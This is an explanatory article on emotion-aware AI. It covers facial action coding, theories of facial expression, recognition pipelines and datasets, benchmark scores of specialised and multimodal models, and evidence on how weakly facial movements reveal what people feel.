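# Emotion-Aware AI: Inferring Feelings from the Face and Using Them to Guide Replies

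## Emotion, facial expression and emotion-aware assistants

Emotion-aware AI is software that estimates how a person feels from signals such as their face, voice, choice of words or heartbeat. Some products only report the estimate, for instance to a market researcher studying how viewers reacted to an advertisement. Others pass it to an assistant, which changes what it says or how it says it. The wider academic field is called affective computing.

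Suppose a designer is working with an AI assistant on a poster for a music festival, with her webcam on. The assistant shows her a first draft, and for about two seconds she silently lowers her brows and presses her lips together. She may dislike the draft, but she may also be reading the small type, working out how to fix the colours, or remembering an unpaid invoice. The assistant could apologise and offer a new version, ask what she thinks, shorten its next message, or carry on. An apology would suit her if she hates the draft but interrupt her if she is busy improving it. The assistant's developers have to decide whether and how the frown should change its behaviour.

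Between the frown and the reply lie several steps:

1. The camera captures a series of still frames.
2. A face detector finds the part of each frame that contains the face.
3. A model measures the face, either as named movements (brows lowered, lips pressed) or as a string of numbers that have no names.
4. The model turns those measurements into an emotion estimate. This can be a label such as "anger", a set of probabilities, or a position on scales of pleasantness and activation.
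5. A written rule or a language model combines the estimate with the conversation so far and selects a change in the reply, or no change. A change that the estimate causes is an adaptation.
6. The designer reacts to the new reply, which gives the camera a new face to record.
7. The company running the assistant keeps or deletes the frames and the estimates.

Not every system has all of these as separate parts. A multimodal language model, which takes images, sound or video as input as well as text, can produce a reply directly from video frames. Its log may then have no emotion score to inspect, such as "anger, 0.6", even though the reply would have been different if the designer had been smiling.

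### Emotion, mood and affect

Psychologists have never agreed on a definition of emotion. A workable definition is a fairly short episode, usually about something in particular, that involves a feeling, some change in the body and an urge to act in some way. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a long review of research on faces, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) caution that a word like "anger" names a category whose members differ a good deal. Irritation at a misplaced logo and rage at a client who won't pay are both anger, but they need not look or feel alike. A mood lasts longer, for hours or days, and often isn't about anything in particular. A designer can be in a low mood all morning and still be pleased with a draft.

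Affect is broader than either. Barrett and colleagues define it as a general property of experience with at least two features: valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant a state is, and arousal, which is how activated or calm it is. Affect is present in every waking moment, including the many in which a person would not report any emotion. Crossing the two scales gives a rough map of states:

| | Unpleasant | Pleasant |
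|---|---|---|
| **Activated** | angry, afraid, frustrated | excited, delighted |
| **Calm** | sad, bored, tired | content, relaxed |

The map is convenient for software because two numbers can replace a long list of labels, but it loses information. Anger and fear fall in the same corner, although an assistant should presumably respond to them differently. Concentration has no obvious place on the map, since people can concentrate happily or miserably.

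Felt emotion is what the person experiences, and researchers usually measure it by asking them (self-report). Perceived emotion is what observers think the person feels. If four of five strangers who watch the designer's two seconds of video choose "annoyed", then "annoyed" is the perceived emotion, even if she was only reading the small type. Most emotion recognition systems learn from observers' labels, so they predict perceived emotion.

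A facial expression, in the plain sense, is a visible configuration of facial movements, described without assuming what it means. Usage varies, which causes confusion. Barrett and colleagues call the neutral description "facial movement" and reserve "facial expression" for a configuration that somebody infers to be expressing an inner state. They want to prevent the slide from "she is scowling", which camera footage can support, to "she is showing anger", which already includes a conclusion about what she feels.

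### Describing a face without interpreting it

The standard notation for the neutral description is the Facial Action Coding System, which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. It breaks any expression down into action units, which are numbered movements that a trained coder can see. AU4 lowers the brows and draws them together, often creasing the skin between them vertically. AU12 pulls the corners of the lips up and back, as in a smile. AU6 raises the cheeks and bunches the skin around the eyes, and a coder who sees it with AU12 writes 6+12. The designer's face at the draft is roughly 4+24, where AU24 presses the lips together. Coders can also grade the strength of each movement and mark when it starts, peaks and fades.

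The Facial Action Coding System (FACS) has nine action units for the upper face and 18 for the lower, plus codes for head and eye position. It has no codes for emotions such as anger. According to *The Facial Action Coding System for Characterization of Human Affective Response*, a review of 55 studies that used FACS to gauge reactions to consumer products, inferring emotions from action units requires separate resources, such as a companion scheme called EMFACS. The review also found studies whose emotional interpretations of action units did not agree with FACS. Detecting AU4 is therefore a different task from detecting anger, even when a program uses AU4 to infer anger.

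### Three accounts of what expressions are

How the 4+24 on the designer's face relates to her feelings depends on what facial expressions are for. Psychologists hold at least three positions on this, and the evidence is extensive and contested.

Ekman argued, from research across cultures, that a few basic emotions each have their own facial signal, which people everywhere produce and recognise. *From seeing to showing* lists his basic emotions as happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise, which combine to form more complex ones. Later researchers in this tradition have proposed twenty or more basic emotions. In this theory, each emotion has a prototype, a typical set of movements, and real instances vary around it. The prototype for anger includes furrowed brows, wide eyes and tightened lips. The theory attributes larger departures to causes outside the emotion, such as display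 rules, which are learned conventions about what to show to whom. On this account the designer's face partly matches anger, since the brows are furrowed and the lips are nearly tightened, but the eyes are not wide. People can also scowl purely from concentration, which Ekman's followers would attribute to some process other than anger.

Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist at Northeastern University and first author of the 2019 review, takes the variation itself to be the normal state of affairs. In her view a brain constructs each instance of emotion out of bodily affect, past experience and the situation at hand, and no fixed facial signal waits inside to be released. Expressions of the same emotion then differ by design. They depend on how the person slept, who else is in the room, whether she is at home or at work, and what happened a moment ago. The meaning of any single signal is "entirely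 relational", in the words of Northeastern University's *Context reconsidered*, a summary of one of her later articles. So nobody could say what the designer's lowered brows mean from the brows alone. The same movement might belong to anger on one occasion and to absorption on the next, and neither would be the exception. (The 2019 review is a joint work and says explicitly that it is not a referendum on Ekman's theory.)

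Alan Fridlund, of the University of California, Santa Barbara, doubts that faces express inner states at all. In the 1990s he drew on the study of animal signals to develop what he calls the behavioural ecology view. *The Behavioral Ecology View of Facial Displays, 25 Years Later* describes displays as serving the displayer's momentary intent towards others. In *Facial Displays Are Tools for Social Influence*, Crivelli and Fridlund compare this view with Ekman's. Ekman would link a smile to happiness, while they read it as an invitation to play or affiliate. They read a pout as a request for help or protection, and a scowl as pressure on the other party to give way. People also make faces when they are alone, which Crivelli and Fridlund explain by arguing that nobody is psychologically alone, because people treat absent friends, pets and crashing computers as partners in an interaction. On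 this view, the designer's frown could be directed at the assistant, meaning something like "change this", or at herself. It would be a sign of what she is about to do rather than of an emotion.

These accounts lead to different designs. If Ekman is right, it is reasonable to train a program to match faces to emotion labels. If Barrett is right, the program needs a great deal of context, preferably about the person it is observing. If Fridlund is right, the program should predict what the person will do next, such as whether the designer is about to reject the draft.

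### From hand coding to assistants with cameras

Charles Darwin compared human and animal expressions in 1872. The Swedish anatomist Carl-Herman Hjortsjö later catalogued facial movements, and Ekman and Friesen built their Facial Action Coding System on his work. For years people coded the movements by hand from film and video, which was slow. Ekman and Friesen, with Joseph Hager, published a major revision of the system in 2002.

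Rosalind Picard, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, named the field of affective computing in her 1997 book of that title. She argued that computers which interact with people would need some ability to recognise and respond to emotion. In 2009 she co-founded Affectiva, which sold software for reading emotion from faces. Microsoft later offered developers an Emotion API that sorted faces into seven emotions plus "neutral". According to Barrett and colleagues, Microsoft told customers that particular facial expressions communicate these emotions universally, which is a simplified form of Ekman's position. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire the feature.

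These programs mostly measured audiences. Multimodal models brought emotion recognition into conversation. At OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in May 2024, a presenter pointed a phone at his own face and asked the model what emotion it could see. VentureBeat's *ChatGPT gets screensharing and real-time video analysis, rivaling Gemini 2* reported that ordinary subscribers got live video in ChatGPT's voice mode at the end of that year.

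### What is on offer in 2026

Among the big companies, Google makes the plainest claim. Google Cloud's *Gemini Live API overview*, a guide for developers building real-time conversations on Gemini, lists a feature called affective dialog, which "adapts response style and tone to match the user's input expression". The feature is part of gemini-3.8-live, the model Google recommends for voice agents. The interface accepts video as well as sound, but the documentation does not mention faces, and "input expression" probably means the voice. The video arrives at one frame per second, so a quick scowl can fall between two frames.

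Google describes its consumer app in similar terms. In March 2026 it introduced Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, which Wu and Ding (2026) presented as Google's best voice model to date. The model then took over live mode in the Gemini app, and The Decoder reported Google's claim that it is better at detecting pitch and emotions. 9to5Google quoted Google as saying the app now "dynamically adjusts its answer length & tone to match the moment".

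More than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through its voice and dictation features. Since July 2026, ChatGPT Voice has run on GPT-Live, a model that processes incoming sound while it is producing speech. It can say "mhmm" or stay silent while the user thinks. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) presents these abilities as better timing and does not claim that the model reads emotion. GPT-Live does not handle camera input in ChatGPT either. Nearly all of ChatGPT's voice users are now on GPT-Live, but live video and screen sharing still run on the older Advanced Voice, according to OpenAI's *Release notes*. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* says that developers who use the model in their own products set its tone, pace and style in the system prompt, which contains instructions written in advance, so the tone is not inferred from the user. Still, a model that works directly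 on sound receives the tremor in a voice along with the words, and its replies may well shift with it, whether or not OpenAI advertises this.

Developers who want to measure facial expressions have to use a specialist provider. Hume AI's *Expression Measurement API* scores the largest faces in an image or live video feed, two by default, on 48 expressions and 27 visible descriptions such as "smile". Hume AI suggests using live measurements to guide a voice agent's next response, tone or pace. Its sample reading for one video frame includes scores of 0.44 for concentration, 0.29 for interest and 0.16 for doubt. The company trained its models on more than 370,000 facial images, from a collection with over a million human ratings, and advertises their agreement with human judges. The scores are therefore best read as estimates of the emotion people perceive in a face. Hume AI warns in *About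 the Science* that expressions "aren't direct windows into the human mind".

Hume AI also used to sell a complete voice assistant, the Empathic Voice Interface, which it described as answering frustration with an apologetic tone and sadness with sympathy. The company set 13 November 2026 as the last day of access to the assistant, but its measuring service remains available.

The newest assistants are video personas. *AI video chatbots are remarkably lifelike* (Fox, 2026) describes Emma and Nora, two animated characters that the Seattle start-up Nuance Labs released in November. Their model processes the user's sound and image while it generates the character's speech and face, so a character can smile or change its tone while the user is still talking. The company counted more than a million conversations by 23 November. Fox does not report whether the model estimates the user's emotion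 as an intermediate step, and it may not need to.

A developer could therefore build the designer's assistant now, though neither Google nor OpenAI advertises a ready-made one. One way is to send the webcam feed to a service like Hume's and write a rule for how the assistant should respond to scores such as "concentration 0.44, doubt 0.16". The other is to send the frames to a multimodal model and let it word the reply without a written rule.

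## From a face image to an emotion estimate

A webcam frame of the designer at her desk is mostly wall, chair and shoulder, and the software has to turn it into an estimate such as "anger, 0.6". It learns to name emotions from pictures that people have labelled, so the meaning of its estimate depends on what those labels mean.

### Finding and straightening the face

A face detector searches the frame and draws a box around each face. Georgiou, Psiris and colleagues (2026), in *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era*, reviewed 167 studies and described how detectors have changed. The old standard, the Viola–Jones detector, looked for simple patterns of light and dark. Many current systems use MTCNN, a chain of three small neural networks that also marks five landmarks: the two eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. RetinaFace, a later detector, works better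 on faces that are turned away, blurred or partly covered.

The program then rotates, shifts and scales the crop until the landmarks sit in standard positions, so that a tilted head does not look like a change of expression. Errors at this stage affect every later step. The detector can also miss the face altogether, and the developer has to decide what the program does then. *ExpressNet-MoE* (Banerjee, Gothwal and Biswas, 2025) describes a pipeline that, when it finds no face, resizes the whole picture and passes it to the network, which returns an emotion even if nobody is in the picture.

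### From pixels to probabilities

A typical crop is 224 pixels square with three colour values per pixel, or about 150,000 numbers. An encoder, the main body of the neural network, reduces them to a much shorter list. ResNet-18, a small encoder used in many of the studies in the review, outputs 512 numbers. Nobody chooses what each number represents, and none has to correspond to a facial feature such as a brow or a lip.

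Developers seldom train an encoder on expressions from scratch, because labelled pictures are scarce. Many of the encoders in the review were first trained to distinguish between celebrities, then trained on pictures with emotion labels. Georgiou and colleagues report that a video model called S2D scored 76% on one benchmark when it started from a network trained on faces, and 71% when it started from one trained on ordinary photographs.

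A final layer converts the short list into one of three kinds of output. The commonest is a set of probabilities over emotion labels. The layer computes a raw score for each label, and a function called softmax turns the scores into shares: it raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the total. Take a program with three labels:

| | Happy | Neutral | Angry |
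|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| e to the power of the score | 2.72 | 4.48 | 7.39 |
| Share of the total (14.59) | 19% | 31% | 51% |

(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.)

The 51% for "angry" in the last cell is a prediction of how a labeller would tag the picture, not the chance that the person is angry. During training, the network receives a picture with a label, and a penalty that grows as the probability it gave to that label shrinks. If, over many similar-looking pictures, half the labels are "angry", 30% are "neutral" and 20% are "happy", the average penalty is smallest when the network outputs those same percentages. Even as a prediction of the label, 51% is accurate only if the network is well calibrated, meaning that about half the pictures it scores at 51% "angry" carry that tag, and training does not guarantee this. The chance that the designer is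 angry depends on other things, including how often people in her situation are angry and how reliably anger shows on a face.

The percentages also depend on the list of labels. Adding a fourth label, "concentrating", with a raw score of 2.0 lowers "angry" from 51% to 34%, although the face has not changed. The standard datasets have no such label, so when someone is concentrating, the program divides the probability among the labels it does have.

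Other programs output valence and arousal, usually as two numbers between −1 and +1. Others output action units, with a separate probability or intensity for each movement. For the designer's frown, that might be a strong AU4 and a moderate AU24. Action unit scores don't have to add up to a fixed total, and they leave open what the movements mean.

### Smoothing over video frames

A camera delivers many frames a second, and frame-by-frame estimates jump about. Saying a word with rounded lips can turn "neutral" into "surprise" for a tenth of a second. Developers therefore smooth the output, often with a running estimate:

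new running estimate = 0.1 × latest frame + 0.9 × previous running estimate

A single odd frame now moves the estimate only a tenth of the way toward that frame's reading. At ten frames a second, the designer's two-second frown covers twenty frames and moves the estimate 88% of the way, since 1 − 0.9²⁰ is 0.88. One second after her face relaxes, nearly a third of the shift remains, so an assistant may respond to a frown that has ended. Lowering the weight of the latest frame to 0.02 steadies the estimate further, but the whole frown then moves it only a third of the way. Frame rate also matters. At the one frame per second of Google's live interface, the frown would cover two frames and, with the original weight of 0.1, move the estimate only 19% of the way.

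Another approach gives the network a whole clip, commonly sixteen frames, so that it can learn how a movement starts and fades. This requires labelled clips. *DFEW* (2020) hired and trained twelve annotators to label its 16,372 clips, with ten of them labelling each clip. For the video dataset Aff-Wild, described in *Deep Affect Prediction in-the-wild* (2018), eight people instead gave continuous ratings of valence and arousal on the scale from −1 to +1.

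### Who wrote the labels

Three collections of still pictures, AffectNet, RAF-DB and FERPlus, dominate the field.

Mollahosseini, Hasani and Mahoor (2017) collected more than a million faces for *AffectNet* by entering 1,250 emotion-related keywords in six languages into three search engines. Twelve annotators labelled about 450,000 of these with an emotion category and with ratings of valence and arousal. Almost every picture was labelled by only one person. To check consistency, the researchers had two people label each of 36,000 pictures. The two chose the same category for 60.7% of them, so for the rest the label depended on which annotator was given the picture.

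Later work has found more problems with these labels. For *Label Quality in AffectNet*, thirteen people relabelled a set of difficult AffectNet faces. They agreed very well on valence and less well on categories, and their labels shifted noticeably towards "neutral" and "happy". In *Revisiting Emotions Representation for Recognition in the Wild*, Cardia Neto, Ferrari and Berretti (2026) found that many pictures had a category that did not fit their valence and arousal values. They compare using a single label to making someone call a cyan object either green or blue, and propose describing each face as a mixture of emotions.

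RAF-DB is smaller, with 29,672 pictures from the photo site Flickr, but it has far more labels. Li, Deng and Du (2017), in *Reliable Crowdsourcing and Deep Locality-Preserving Learning for Expression Recognition in the Wild*, recruited 315 university students and staff, gave them an hour's tutorial on emotion, and collected about forty labels per picture. An algorithm then took the majority label for each picture, estimated each person's reliability from how often they matched it, re-estimated the labels with people weighted by reliability, and repeated the process. Li and colleagues kept the labels of 285 people and report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.966.

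Cronbach's alpha measures how stable the pooled result of many raters is, and it rises with the number of raters, so a value of 0.966 does not mean that individual raters agreed almost perfectly. By the standard formula, forty raters whose answers correlate with one another at only about 0.4 would reach that value. Their pooled ratings would reliably show what the group sees, but any two raters may still differ a good deal.

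FERPlus is a relabelled version of FER-2013, a set of 35,887 greyscale images, each 48 by 48 pixels, that its two creators had labelled themselves. According to *A comparative study of emotion recognition methods using facial expressions* (2022), ten crowd workers labelled each image in FERPlus and could also answer "unknown" or "not a face". A model can therefore be trained on the distribution of votes, such as five for "angry", three for "neutral" and two for "happy". *Training Deep Networks for Facial Expression Recognition with Crowd-Sourced Label Distribution* (2016) found that this gave better accuracy than training on the winning label alone. Researchers still often test models against only the winning label and discard images where "unknown" won.

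None of these projects could ask the people in the pictures what they felt. *RAF-AU Database* (2020) points out that nobody knows the state of mind of someone whose photograph came from the internet, so the labels record perceived emotion. Scores on these datasets therefore cannot show how well perceived emotion matches felt emotion.

### Accuracy, F1 and the rare emotions

Accuracy is the share of pictures for which the program's top label matches the dataset's. It can be high even when the program fails completely on a rare emotion. *Expression Analysis Based on Face Regions in Read-world Conditions* (2019) lists 3,068 pictures in RAF-DB's standard test set, of which 1,185 are happy, 680 are neutral and only 74 are fearful. A program that answered "happy" every time would get 39%, and one that missed every fearful face but got everything else right would get 98%.

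The F1 score for a single emotion reveals this by combining precision (the share of faces labeled fearful that really were fearful) with recall (the share of fearful faces the program found). Suppose a test set has 74 fearful faces, and a program labels 60 faces as fearful, 37 of them correctly. Its precision is 37 out of 60, or 62%, and its recall is 37 out of 74, or 50%. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, which here is 55%. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all the emotions, with each emotion weighted equally. The program that always answers "happy" gets a macro F1 of 8%.

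Class imbalance also harms training. RAF-DB's training set has 4,772 happy faces and 281 fearful ones, a ratio of about 17 to 1, so when a face is ambiguous, the network usually does better by guessing a common emotion.

### What specialised models score

Georgiou and colleagues collected results for programs that recognise facial expressions. They took the figures from the original publications, whose test conditions differ, so small gaps between programs' scores mean little.

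| Benchmark | Material | Labels | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAF-DB | web photographs | 7 | 92.6% |
| FERPlus | small grey web pictures | 8 | 91.6% |
| AffectNet, without contempt | web photographs | 7 | 68.4% |
| AffectNet, with contempt | web photographs | 8 | 68.5% |
| DFEW | video clips | 7 | 76.0% (77.5% with sound) |
| FERV39k | video clips | 7 | 52.6% |

AffectNet is harder with eight labels, although its two rows look equally hard. Programs tested both ways score roughly three to five points lower when contempt is on the list. The 68.5% is an outlier from a 2020 model, and the next best result with eight labels is 65.1%, from 2026. An AffectNet score is hard to use if the number of labels isn't given.

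The choice of test pictures can matter as much. Banerjee and colleagues report 74.8% on seven labels and 72.6% on eight, which would beat everything in the table, but they used a subset of 28,175 AffectNet pictures and made their own training and test split. On RAF-DB, where they kept the usual split, the same design reached 84.3%, eight points below the top results.

RAF-DB is much easier than AffectNet partly because of which pictures are in its usual test. The test draws on the "single-label" part of RAF-DB, which includes a picture only if exactly one emotion got more than a seventh of the weighted votes. Only 15,339 of the 29,672 pictures qualify. If annotators were split between "angry" and "neutral" over the designer's frown, the test would leave it out, but her assistant would still have to deal with it.

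AffectNet includes ambiguous faces, each labelled by one person, which limits how accurate any program can be. Georgiou and colleagues note that the best scores are similar to the 60.7% agreement between annotators, and read this as a possible ceiling set by the labels. The ceiling can be somewhat higher than 60.7%. If the shares of labellers choosing each emotion for a picture are p₁, p₂ and so on, two labellers agree with probability p₁² + p₂² + …, while a program that always picks the most common label matches a labeller with probability equal to the largest share. That share is at least the sum of squares and at most its square root. Averaged over all the pictures, 60.7% agreement therefore puts the best possible accuracy between about 61% and 78%, provided the test pictures are about as ambiguous as the ones with two labels. A score of 68% could be close to the best possible or about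 ten points below it.

Programs do much worse on image collections they did not train on. The still-picture version of S2D scored 92.2% on RAF-DB when trained on it and 76.2% when trained on AffectNet. On AffectNet, it scored 66.4% when trained there and 47.6% when trained on RAF-DB. Posed training pictures transfer even less well. A simple classifier that Li and colleagues trained on laboratory photographs of acted expressions averaged 39% on RAF-DB's six emotions. These cross-collection figures are the more realistic guide for the designer's webcam, because no training set includes her face, lighting or desk.

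Scores for the other kinds of output are moderate. The best action unit detectors reach an average F1 of about 65% and 63% on the two standard sets of laboratory video. So even systems that only describe the face, without interpreting it, make many errors.

Researchers score valence and arousal estimates with the concordance correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions. Unlike ordinary correlation, it penalises a constant error. If a program's valence estimates are always exactly 0.3 above the labels, ordinary correlation is still 1, but concordance drops to 0.78 (for labels with a standard deviation of 0.4). One of the best programs reaches 0.73 for valence and 0.64 for arousal on AffectNet. On Aff-Wild2, a video collection, the highest values are 0.55 for valence and 0.62 for arousal.

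### Multimodal language models as recognisers

A multimodal language model can do the same job without a dedicated classifier. The developer sends it a picture, lists the possible emotions and asks it to choose. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models this way in *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models*, using about 11,000 pictures from the test sets of RAF-DB, FERPlus, AffectNet and SFEW, a set of film stills.

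Four of the 20 models got more than 60% right overall. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash led with 61.6%, and three freely downloadable models scored within a percentage point of it. The best result on AffectNet was 50.5%, from Gemini 2.5 Pro. On RAF-DB, the best general model reached 78.7%, compared with 92.6% for specialised programs. All 20 models date from 2025 or earlier, and Google has since replaced both Gemini models, so the gap may have narrowed.

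Scores varied widely by emotion. Eleven models scored above 80% on happiness, while six models scored zero on contempt, where the best score was Gemini 2.5 Pro's 20.5%. Scores on fear and disgust were also low across models. Zhang and colleagues call these per-emotion figures accuracies, but they are almost certainly F1 scores, because for several models their average equals the overall F1 reported elsewhere in the paper.

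On RAF-DB, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 22.9% and GPT-5 scored 23.1%, barely above the 22.2% that a program would get by answering "neutral" to every picture. Zhang and colleagues report that the models did nearly that. They attribute it to blurry pictures in which the models could not find enough detail, and to a habit of falling back on "neutral". But the same pattern would appear if OpenAI had trained the models to avoid judging people's feelings from their faces, and the benchmark results don't show which explanation is right. Either way, an assistant that relied on these models would classify nearly everyone as neutral.

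Zhang and colleagues raised an open model's score from 53.8% to 68.8%, ahead of all 20 models, by training it on public expression datasets. They also taught it to write out its reasoning before it answers, using examples that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote after being given each picture and its correct label. An explanation such as "the brows are drawn together, which suggests anger" therefore imitates after-the-fact justifications and may not describe how the model reached its answer.

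In *Facial-R1*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2025) try to tie the explanation to the face. They train a vision-language model to name the action units it detects before it gives an emotion. They reward it for matching the action units that annotators marked (measured by F1 score), giving the correct emotion label, and using the right format. A developer could then check whether a named action unit, such as AU4, was really there. The emotion part of the reward still depends on a dataset's label.

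A language model may have something like an internal emotion score even if it never reports one. Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, averaged the internal activity of three models over many pictures of each emotion to find a direction in each model's internal space for anger, fear and so on. Adding such a direction while one of the models processed faces from RAF-DB changed the emotion it named for 47% of the pictures, but the gender it named for only 2%. Adding the anger or fear direction also made the model more likely to call the face dangerous, so an internal emotion estimate can affect judgements that aren't explicitly about emotion.

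Xing and colleagues also compared the directions with one another and found that the arrangement of the emotions depended more on the picture dataset than on the model. Disgust lay closer to happiness, and fear closer to anger, with RAF-DB pictures than with AffectNet pictures. Much of how a model represents disgust therefore seems to reflect the conventions of the dataset.

### Forty emotions, four experts

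Six or seven emotion labels are a coarse set for a creative assistant, where interest, doubt or relief might matter more. EmoNet-Face-HQ is a benchmark with 40 emotion categories and 2,500 computer-generated portraits. Four psychology experts rated each portrait on every category from 0 (absent) to 7 (as strong as possible). The researchers concluded that, on average, vision-language models did not reliably beat random guessing, and trained their own specialized model.

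Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues (2026), in *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models*, attributed much of that verdict to how the benchmark prompted the models. One prompt required a written list of exactly 25 emotions for each face, so a model that detected three had to make up 22 more, all of which counted against it. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored at chance level with this prompt. With another prompt that let it name about five emotions, it scored 0.43, close to the experts' agreement with one another on the five emotions they agreed on most.

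The scores here are weighted kappas. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With the weighting, a four-point disagreement on the scale counts sixteen times as much as a one-point disagreement.

Hallmen and colleagues then asked eleven downloadable models a separate question for each emotion, "Does this face express X?", and recorded the probability each model gave to "yes" as its next word. For each emotion, they ranked the pictures by this probability and assigned ratings from 0 to 7 in the proportions the experts had used on a separate half of the pictures, with the highest probabilities getting the highest ratings. This method can detect emotions that a model's written reply leaves out. For example, three of the four experts saw some elation in one portrait, but a model's written reply listed ten emotions without including it. The same model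 gave "yes" a probability of only 1.1% for elation, but that was higher than for 84% of the other portraits.

Hallmen and colleagues scored eleven models on the five emotions the experts agreed on most (elation, amusement, anger, surprise and gratitude). The models averaged 0.425 on their written ratings and 0.553 on their probabilities. About half the gain came from asking about one emotion at a time, and half from reading a probability instead of a printed answer. Two experts agreed with each other at 0.468, and all eleven models scored "above expert agreement" with the probabilities.

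On average, a model's ratings are closer to an expert's than a second expert's are. That is a real result, but the bar is low. Over all 40 emotions the experts agreed at only 0.202, and on interest they did no better than chance. For one portrait, one expert rated relief at 7, another gave it a 3, and two rated it absent. Each expert's ratings partly reflect what all four see and are partly personal, so a model that has learned mostly the common part can be closer to each expert than the experts are to each other. If the personal parts are independent, a model that captured the common part perfectly would score about 0.68 on the five best emotions (the square root of 0.468), so 0.553 leaves room for improvement.

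Hallmen and colleagues also used a stricter test. They compared the average of three experts' ratings with the fourth expert's, which gave 0.563, and only one model clearly beat that. The benchmark can show that a model rates faces much as psychologists do, but it can't test whether the model detects felt emotion, because the portraits were generated by software and don't show real people's feelings.

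The benchmark also included Hume AI's commercial face model, which scored 0.463 on the five best emotions, level with the experts.

The designer's assistant would get a cruder measurement from a rating that a language model writes out, such as "anger: 6", than from the model's underlying probabilities, but not every provider shows these to developers. The method's advantage also shrank on real faces. Hallmen and colleagues tried it on 2,052 photographs of 171 people posing six expressions, where the models had to pick a single answer. Accuracy rose by three percentage points on average, though two of the eleven models got worse. The average gain disappeared when the researchers removed the neutral faces and the option "neutral".

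## How well facial movements show what a person feels

A program that scores 92% on RAF-DB has matched the majority view of strangers on that share of its photographs. The score doesn't measure whether those strangers were right about what the people pictured felt. To study that, psychologists have to work with live subjects. They bring about an emotion, film the face, and look for independent evidence of what the person felt.

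If an assistant sees the designer scowl at the draft and concludes that she is angry, it has made what Barrett and colleagues call a reverse inference, reasoning from a visible movement to a hidden state. The reliability of that conclusion depends on the probability of anger given a scowl, p(anger | scowl). Most experiments instead measure p(scowl | anger), or how often angry people scowl. These probabilities can differ greatly. For example, most professional basketball players are tall, but very few tall people play professional basketball.

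Barrett and colleagues therefore ask three things about any proposed link between a face and an emotion:

- **Reliability.** When people are angry, how often do they scowl?
- **Specificity.** How often do people scowl when they are not angry?
- **Generalisability.** Do the answers hold outside the laboratory, and in other cultures?

They also want evidence of validity, meaning that the person really was in the emotional state the researchers had in mind. By their account, studies almost never address this.

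Inferring what people feel from their faces can have grave consequences. A Texas court sentenced Melissa Lucio to death in 2008 after a Texas Ranger testified that her lowered head and averted gaze were signs of guilt. Barrett and colleagues' conclusion that nobody can read feelings or guilt from a face helped halt her execution in 2022, according to InternetUA's *Від усмішки Мони Лізи до судових вироків* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. An appeals court declined to overturn the verdict in 2026.

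### How often angry people scowl

By a common convention, the link between an emotion and a face is strong if the expected face appears at least 70% of the time, moderate if at least 40%, and weak if at least 20%. Barrett and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 participants. Most were laboratory studies in which researchers showed or did something meant to evoke an emotion and recorded people's faces. The expected face appeared in 19% of emotional events on average, and in 15% to 25% for individual emotions. In an enlarged version with 76 studies and 4,487 participants, the average was 22%.

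Estimates for anger are somewhat higher. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues, 2021) cites meta-analytic results of about 30%. The newest figure comes from a 2026 article by Barrett and other researchers in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. According to InternetUA's report of the article, people in Western studies scowl on 35% of the occasions when they are angry and otherwise do something else, such as banging a fist on the table. All of these values are in or below the weak band, so an assistant that relied on scowls to detect anger would miss most of it.

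The true rate could be higher than the experiments suggest. A researcher who takes something away from a participant may assume this caused anger when it caused only mild annoyance or confusion, and a missing scowl then wrongly counts against the theory. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge this problem. No instrument detects anger directly, so every study relies on the researcher, an observer or the participant to judge whether anger was present.

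The link between feelings and facial movements also appears weak in observations outside the laboratory. One team filmed families at home over four days. In situations that anger children, such as a parent's refusal or a quarrel with a sibling, the children raised their voices 42% of the time and scowled 16% of the time. Two studies of judo fighters looked for the smile with raised cheeks (6+12), which many psychologists have regarded as the sign of real happiness. Only 8 of 55 winners made it in one study and 25 of 119 in the other. Interacting with the audience predicted the smile better than the fighters' reported happiness did, which is roughly what one would expect from Fridlund's theory of displays.

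People come much closer to the textbook faces when they pose than when they move their faces spontaneously during emotional events. When researchers asked students in several countries to show how they express an emotion, the poses for anger, fear and surprise shared features to a moderate to strong degree. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the textbook faces are stereotypes that people know and can perform on request, rather than the typical way of showing an emotion. This would help explain why programs trained on posed photographs do so badly on ordinary ones.

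### How often a scowl means something else

Researchers have paid much less attention to specificity. Most of the studies in the meta-analysis did not report how often the expected face appeared when the emotion was absent. Le Mau and colleagues tried to measure specificity using professional actors, whose work requires believable facial expressions.

The researchers used 604 photographs by Howard Schatz, who had given actors detailed scenes to play. In one, a biker walks out of a bar just as a man in a Porsche backs into his Harley. The researchers had 839 people read the scenes without the photographs and rate them for 13 emotions, then used the ratings to assign each scene to an emotion. Three experts coded the faces by hand in FACS, because the automatic programs the researchers tried got some action units systematically wrong.

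They then compared each face with the proposed prototype for its emotion. The match score is twice the number of action units they share, divided by the number in the face plus the number in the prototype. The designer's face is 4+24. A simple version of the anger prototype is 4+5+23, where AU5 raises the upper eyelids and AU23 tightens the lips. The two share only AU4, so the score is 2 × 1 ÷ (2 + 3) = 0.4, just enough for a moderate match.

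Most emotions fell short of that. The median scores for happiness (0.50), fear (0.44) and surprise (0.44) were moderate. Awe scored 0.63, but that was based on only two scenes. The actors scowled in about 30% of the anger scenes, and half of their scowls came in scenes with other emotional meanings. Using only the most emotional scenes did not produce more textbook faces, but it raised the average share of those faces that appeared in scenes of a different emotion from 58% to 77%, perhaps because intense scenes tend to evoke several emotions at once.

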